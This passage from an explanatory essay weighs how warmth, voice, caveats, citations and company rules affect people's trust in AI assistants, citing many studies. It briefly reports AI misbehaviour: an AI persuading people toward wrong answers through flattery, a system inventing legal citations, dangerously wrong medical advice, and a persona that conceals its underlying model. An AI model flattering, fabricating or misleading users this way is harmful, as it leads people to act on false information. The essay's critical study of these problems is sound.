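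*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found excessive trust in a different situation. An AI wrongly classified invented patients as sensitive or not sensitive to a treatment. Doctors then treated the patients and struggled to learn from the results that both groups responded equally. A rule that raised or lowered all doctors' trust would therefore correct one kind of mistake and worsen the other.

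People with less knowledge have more to gain from following a good system. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, none of the students without the model found the diagnosis.

Members of the public did much worse in a larger trial. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them to name the possible conditions and decide what to do (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Given the whole scenario, three language models could name a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People who used their own methods, such as a web search, did better than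 those using the models.

Only part of that gap comes from people ignoring good advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, and many users then omitted it from their answers. But only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users' final lists were barely better at 38.7%, so users apparently could not tell which suggestions were good. A warmer voice might have persuaded them to accept more suggestions, but most of the extra ones would have been wrong.

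More trust would also have been dangerous in some cases. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Presenting advice in a better way may help people choose when to follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and others saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, 30% of the diagnoses in the reasoning group matched its answer, while 63% to 80% of those in the list group matched the first diagnosis on the list. When GPT-4 was right, 91% to 94% of the diagnoses in the reasoning group matched its answer.

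That is close to the selective user in the sums above. The reasoning group was 12.2 points more accurate than radiologists without AI, but some of that gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists in the study.

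Underreliance can kill people outside medicine too. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected the identification. In the paper's experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy had better-calibrated trust in an algorithm's advice about targets than members of the public did. Training may be one reason, although the cadets probably differed from the public in other ways.

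### Blind, older and distressed users

A blind person may need an assistant that speaks, but a plain, clear voice gives the same access to an answer as Maya's warm one. Someone who listens for hours a day may value a pleasant voice for comfort alone, and a harsh one could be a burden, especially for a person with hearing loss. There is little direct evidence about how warmth affects blind or older users, so a rule that removed it from every product would risk inconveniencing them.

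The case for warmth may be strongest for people in distress. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) puts the number of suicide-related conversations with ChatGPT at over a million a week. If a cold reply makes someone leave, they may miss advice that would have helped them.

But people also value these conversations for reasons other than warmth. *Generative Confidants* (2026) used diaries and interviews to study 24 people who turned to AI for emotional support. Seventeen said they felt safer from judgment, or from having their secrets passed on, than they would with a person. All 24 valued information that fitted their situation, and accurate understanding was important to their trust. A system could offer all of this without a human name or affectionate language. A more humanlike design might even weaken the feeling of safety, since part of the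 appeal was that no person was listening.

These 24 people had chosen to use AI for support, so they cannot show how others would respond or whether the conversations improved anyone's health. In the Oxford study, warmth training added the most errors when messages expressed sadness, so the users most likely to want comfort may get the least reliable answers. The researchers measured errors on factual questions, so they could not weigh those errors against any comfort the warm models gave.

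An assistant can be both warm and accurate. It could say, "I'm sorry you've had such a bad week, but please throw that rice away." The hard part is training a model to do this consistently, and testing it with sad or mistaken users as well as with neutral questions.

### Letting users test the system

Developers could encourage people to test a system's reliability themselves instead of removing cues. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic, questionable or unfair answers from a chatbot. Participants had 551 conversations and could flag anything that seemed wrong. They often failed to find the problems they expected, and their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose on average whether or not they had found a fault.

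The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many participants used trick questions as their own test of the AI. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, and could miss subtler social biases. They also took a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations as signs of reliability.

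A short test is poor evidence about occasional faults. Participants had about two conversations each. If a chatbot gave an unfair answer in one conversation out of 50, someone who had two would have a 96% chance of seeing no unfair answers (0.98 × 0.98), so seeing none should barely change their opinion of its fairness.

Some of the increase in trust may have been reasonable. A person who expected constant political bias and saw none had a reason to trust the chatbot more. Trusting it more after finding a fault is harder to justify, unless the fault was milder than expected. People may also have come to trust the chatbot simply because it was useful, in which case their trust would have risen even if nobody had asked them to test it.

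People learn which AI to trust when someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions with an AI, on subjects such as physics and probability. In the early conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the AI with the bad record 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that a good record made no difference.

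The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a trial run got 47% right with two options per question, so most participants had little chance of catching the AI's mistakes on their own. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success, but the finding is another reason to be wary of an assistant that wins people over with praise.

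Learning that an AI system makes things up lowers some people's trust in it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust after encountering false AI answers and 20% a small one, while 49% said their trust had not changed. Some of those who lost trust had probably first heard of the problem during the survey. Telling people about it may therefore lower their trust when their own testing often fails to, though it doesn't help them decide which answers are false.

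### Citations

A citation can help people catch a mistake if they open it and the page clearly contradicts the answer. An earlier experiment found that people relied less on wrong answers when a system provided sources. But a citation that nobody opens works much like a confident tone, raising trust without showing that the answer is right. Biswas and Lin cite evidence that citations can increase trust even when the sources give an answer little support. They also describe the American case of *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court punished lawyers for submitting legal authorities that an AI system had invented.

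People may seldom open the links a chatbot provides. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, every answer the chatbot had prepared came with working links, and many participants checked other websites. But the chatbot's links made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Participants seem to have preferred to run their own searches.

Those searches did not clearly make participants more accurate. Participants who consulted another AI tended to do better, but those who visited more ordinary websites did not. The quiz was an unusually hard test of web searching because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so someone trying to confirm a wrong answer could easily have found support for it. Yazan and colleagues also cite experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

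A link is more useful if it takes the reader to the sentence that supports the claim. For the rice question, a link to a food-safety agency's home page would make the answer look official but leave the reader to find the relevant guidance. A reader who clicked a link to the agency's storage times would see the mistake in seconds.

### Warnings and forced pauses

A general notice that AI can make mistakes is easy to ignore, and in the false-health-claims experiment a warning icon alone did not lower trust. Warnings about particular answers may work better. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warned people about risks while they used a chatbot. Participants became more cautious about individual answers, but their overall trust in chatbots stayed much the same. That is roughly what a good warning should do, since people who distrusted everything would also reject correct answers.

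These results are self-reported, so they do not show how many false answers people rejected. Some participants also described the tool as reassuring or as a safety net. If people assume that any answer without a warning is safe, the tool could make them more likely to believe the mistakes it misses.

Forced pauses, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make people do something before they can accept an answer, such as wait or write down their own. Biswas and Lin cite evidence that these measures can reduce overreliance but take more effort.

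They can also lead people to reject right answers. In the earlier example, the AI is right 85% of the time, and people follow 90% of its answers and are right 83% of the time. If a pause cut the share of wrong answers they followed from 90% to 60%, but also cut the share of right answers they followed from 90% to 80%, their accuracy would still be 83%. The AI gives so many more right answers than wrong ones that the smaller drop in following right answers cancels the benefit of the larger drop in following wrong ones.

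Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions made doctors more accurate if given before the doctors had formed their own ideas, but helped very little afterwards. A pause that makes a doctor settle on a diagnosis before seeing the advice might therefore prevent automatic agreement but also remove most of the advice's value.

Developers could reserve pauses for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm. Someone asking how much paracetamol to give a child might be willing to enter the child's weight and check the label before seeing a dose. Few people would put up with a similar delay every time they asked about the weather.

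## What developers and lawmakers now require

Companies that make AI models decide when the models should express doubt, how friendly they should be and how they should sound. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules. Businesses that build products on the models can change some of these rules, and users can change others. Legislators can overrule the companies, the businesses and the users.

OpenAI (2025) sets out its rules for the models behind ChatGPT in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a revision on August 18, 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer principles for teenagers, but they mention no change to the October 2025 rules on warmth and voices. Anthropic's equivalent document for its model Claude is *Claude's Constitution* (2026).

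### When to express doubt

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI ranks the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. *One Bias After Another* recommended a similar order for reward models, which in practice scored confident mistakes above hedged ones.

A ranking alone does not determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each result is than the next. Suppose the five results are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model's chance of being right is p. The average scores are:

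confident answer: 4p

hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

no answer: 2

With these scores, hedging is never the best choice. A confident answer scores most when p, the chance of being right, is above 50%, and silence scores most when it is below. If a confident mistake loses 4 points instead of scoring zero, a confident answer averages 8p − 4 points, and hedging is best when p is between 50% and about 83%. If it lost 14 points, the upper limit would rise to about 94%.

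OpenAI gives no such numbers but applies the same logic. It says models should express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does, and do so more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. A model that is unsure whether old rice is safe to eat should say so, since the listener might then check before eating it.

OpenAI prefers that its models express uncertainty with ordinary phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages, unless someone asks for numbers. It also wants them to avoid excessive hedging and reminders that they are AI, which users may find condescending. Bhat and Long, by contrast, want each system to remind users regularly that it has no feelings.

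Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match its accuracy. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the honesty traits the company wants Claude to have. *π+€+π Claude's Constitution* (2026) quotes a line in which Claude acknowledges "its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant".

These rules describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to give more accurate answers with fewer unnecessary caveats. Whether this helps users depends on which caveats are removed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and attaches caveats to 30 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones, so that 33% of its caveated answers are wrong. If the developer removes 20 caveats, all from right answers, 60% of the caveated answers are wrong, and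 the remaining caveats are a much better warning. If the developer instead removes 10 from right answers and 10 from wrong ones, only 20% of the caveated answers are wrong. This matches the model's overall error rate, so answers with caveats are no more likely to be wrong than the others.

### Manipulation and dependence

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue their own agenda by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding facts or selective emphasis. This rule does not clearly apply to Maya's voice, because her makers chose it and it could make people more trusting even if the model had no agenda. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation, but it is unclear whether choosing a voice because people trust it would count.

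Anthropic's rules come closer to covering cues such as voice and tone. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, which adapts the text as advice for people, includes rules against creating false urgency, exploiting emotions and using "dishonest persuasion techniques". A companion chatbot could break the rule on emotions through its tone alone. But these rules cover manipulation that goes against users' interests, and there is little evidence about whether a warm voice manipulates users in this way.

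Anthropic also tells Claude not to encourage people to depend on it unless they would, on reflection, endorse that dependence. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case depending on Claude for it is fine. Few people would endorse believing more wrong answers because they liked a voice, but they would have to know about the effect to judge it, just as they would to consent to it.

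OpenAI limits emotional closeness more directly. If a user mentions feeling lonely, the assistant may offer sympathy and conversation, but OpenAI lists the reply "I wish I could be right there with you to hold you" as a violation.

### Warmth and voices

Neither company requires a machine-like manner. OpenAI says its models should be warm, humorous and kind, but should by default sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. They may not pretend to be human or to have feelings. When a sad user asks how the assistant is doing, OpenAI doesn't want it to invent a bad mood or state flatly that a language model has no feelings. OpenAI's preferred reply begins "I'm chugging along as always" and turns the conversation back to the user.

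Spoken answers should show suitable emotion, "as if they are spoken by a human". In June 2025, OpenAI gave paying users a voice with more realistic pauses and more expressive empathy and sarcasm. OpenAI is therefore making its voices sound more human, whereas the ring modulator, which companies would have to adopt voluntarily, would do the opposite.

OpenAI's voice rules still allow an assistant to sound more tentative when its answer is less certain. The assistant must keep the preset voice chosen by the user or developer, but it may vary its tone and pace as a person would. OpenAI's advice on delivery is about emotion and engagement, so a developer who wanted this would need to add a rule about confidence.

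Anthropic also trains Claude to have a personality, with traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, according to *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow their makers' rules. Businesses can give Claude a different persona, so one of them could use it to build Maya. She could be as friendly as the business liked, within Anthropic's other rules, but she could not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wanted to know.

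### Who can change the rules

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it.

| Rule in the October 2025 Model Spec | Who can override it in a conversation |
| --- | --- |
| Do not undermine users' relationships with other people | Nobody |
| Use only the preset voice | OpenAI |
| Add a disclaimer to medical, legal or financial information | OpenAI and businesses |
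| Be honest about confidence | OpenAI, businesses and users, by explicit instruction |
| Express uncertainty | The same groups, even by implication |
| Be warm | The same groups, even by implication |

A request to talk like a pirate, for example, is enough to override OpenAI's default against swearing. A business that told Maya to be brisk and upbeat might similarly get fewer hedges without asking for them. The stronger rule on honesty would still apply, so she should not claim to be certain when she isn't, unless someone explicitly told her to.

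In one of OpenAI's examples, a company calls its bot Fred and instructs it to hide that it is based on GPT-4. OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The reply discloses that Fred is a bot, but the persona makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the answers, which was Shneiderman's complaint about systems that call themselves "I".

OpenAI gives businesses this freedom partly because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose customers. Annoying restrictions may well drive customers away, but a voice that makes people accept more mistakes is less likely to, because users who don't notice the mistakes have no reason to leave.

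Anthropic has a similar system. Businesses can adjust Claude within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within limits set by the business. A bank could therefore give Claude a cheerful persona and stop customers from changing it. Anthropic has the final say. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the arrangement to a "privately governed polity". Users can complain or leave, but they cannot vote to change the rules.

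### What the law can add

Disclosure laws address the risk that people will mistake an AI for a human, not the risk that they will trust it when they shouldn't. *Should AI systems behave like people?*, the UK AI Security Institute's report on a 2024 survey, notes that California had made deceptive anthropomorphism illegal and that the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI.

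Bans on false credentials would address a different problem. Suppose Maya introduced herself as a licensed dietitian. A human dietitian's licence is evidence of expertise because it takes years of training to get, but a chatbot can claim one without any training. If enough chatbots did so, the claim would no longer be evidence of expertise, even when a real dietitian made it.

OpenAI says its models should give medical information without a definitive diagnosis, and should add that they are not professionals or suggest seeing one. If a user reports feeling dizzy on standing up, OpenAI rejects the bare answer "You have orthostatic hypotension." It prefers an answer that explains the condition (a sudden drop in blood pressure), gives other possible causes and advises when to see a doctor. This rule on professional advice is weaker than a legal ban because a business can explicitly switch it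 off, subject to OpenAI's separate usage policies, whereas a law could bind the business as well.

Legal limits on humanlike design would come closest to suppressing it, but they could be restricted to certain users or products. OpenAI already treats teenagers differently. It added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified how its models should handle relational conversations with them. A legislator could start from rules like these to stop chatbots from professing love to children, but it would be much harder to define how warm a voice may sound to an adult asking an everyday question.

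Lawmakers also have to choose between precise rules and general standards. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic therefore relies mostly on judgment and keeps firm rules for a few especially serious matters. An inspector could test "never claim a medical licence" with a few hundred questions. "Never exploit emotions" covers far more possible harms, but two inspectors could disagree about whether the same reply broke it.

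The EU also makes some use of companies' own rules. Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* describes a voluntary code of practice whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They agree to provide a specification of how they intend a model to behave, including its principles, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). The article gives August 2, 2026 as the expected start of full enforcement of the AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. A company can specify as much warmth as it likes, but outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the specification.

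### What people say they want

In March 2024, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, surveyed 1,583 British adults with the polling company Deltapoll. The survey covered text chatbots because few people had spoken to a chatbot aloud. About a third of respondents had never used a chatbot.

| Subject | More sceptical of humanlike AI | Less sceptical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer-service agents should make clear whether they are human | 68% | 16% |
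| Chatbots expressing joy or loneliness | 61% | 19% |
| Relationships with AI, even if they relieve loneliness | 65% | 17% |
| A formal manner, or a funny and informal one | 48% | 22% |
| Chatbots using phrases such as "happy to help" | 26% | 52% |

The rest were undecided. The Institute wrote two opposite versions of each statement and showed each version to half the respondents, because people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

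Most respondents objected to emotional claims but not to polite phrases that sound emotional. This is close to OpenAI's rule, which lets a model respond naturally to small talk but not claim to have feelings. The finding gives less support to a ban on all humanlike wording. People who had used chatbots were also more comfortable with "I think" and "I believe", which such a ban might remove.

These opinions may have changed. OpenAI demonstrated a much more natural voice two months after the survey, and many more people have used chatbots since. In the later ten-country study, most participants wanted future systems to be more humanlike. Comparing the two results doesn't show how opinion changed, though, because the later study covered different countries and asked a different question. Its participants had also just had a friendly chat with a chatbot, while the British respondents were judging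 chatbots in general.

Surveys are better evidence of what people find acceptable in a chatbot's manner than of what protects them, because people cannot tell whether that manner made them believe something false.

### Would a plainer assistant lose users?

OpenAI often changes ChatGPT's conversational style. In January 2026 it made one model's default personality more conversational, and in February it made the tone more measured. A March update removed caveats and reduced "overly declarative phrasing", and OpenAI said the update directly reflected user feedback. Later that month, the company cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

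Only some of these changes made the assistant warmer, and users disliked some phrasing that opponents of trust-building language would also remove. The updates are evidence that OpenAI responds to complaints about style. But OpenAI does not report how many people complained or left, and the updates do not show how many users a much colder assistant would lose.

ChatGPT users can already choose its style and adjust its warmth and use of emojis. A company could therefore make its default assistant plain and let people who miss the warmth turn it back on. This would mainly protect users who never change the settings.

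The main argument that companies have little choice over how their AI systems behave is that competition will push all systems towards whatever users prefer. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) take this argument seriously and accept that competition could even favour flattering systems, but they think companies still have considerable freedom. Companies with very different cultures can succeed in the same market, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already behave differently. Some changes could also bring large benefits with little downside. For example, users might find it mildly annoying when an assistant encourages them to reflect on their values, but not annoying enough to switch.

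MacAskill and Davidson focus mainly on traits such as honesty and obedience, and their argument applies better to some presentational cues than to others. An assistant that hedged only when a mistake could be dangerous would rarely annoy anyone. Users would hear a harsh voice in every spoken conversation, so they are more likely to leave because of it. Competition therefore probably leaves more room for honest hedging than for a robotic voice.

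If users do care about warmth, a company that made its assistant less warm might lose customers, but very few if its rivals did the same. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year with warm assistants. The table uses invented figures to show what one of them would earn under different choices.

| | Rival stays warm | Rival becomes plain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company stays warm | $100 million | $110 million |
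| Company becomes plain | $90 million | $98 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by staying warm. If both became plain, each would lose only $2 million, from people who stopped using AI. In a market like this, a law that made both companies plain would cost each of them much less than becoming plain alone. The law would be worth having only if plain assistants led to better decisions, since otherwise it would take away something people enjoyed for no benefit. If users barely cared about warmth, a company could become plain without waiting for a law.

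The drawbacks of plainer assistants may also depend on when they are introduced. MacAskill and Davidson argue that the public does not yet have firm expectations of AI, and that the systems people meet first will shape what they expect later. If they are right, people used to warm assistants might find a plain one rude, while people who grew up with plain ones might find a warm one strange. A company or government that wanted plainer assistants would then find it easier to introduce them before people got used to something else. Text chatbots are already widespread, so much of the opportunity to do this with them may have passed.
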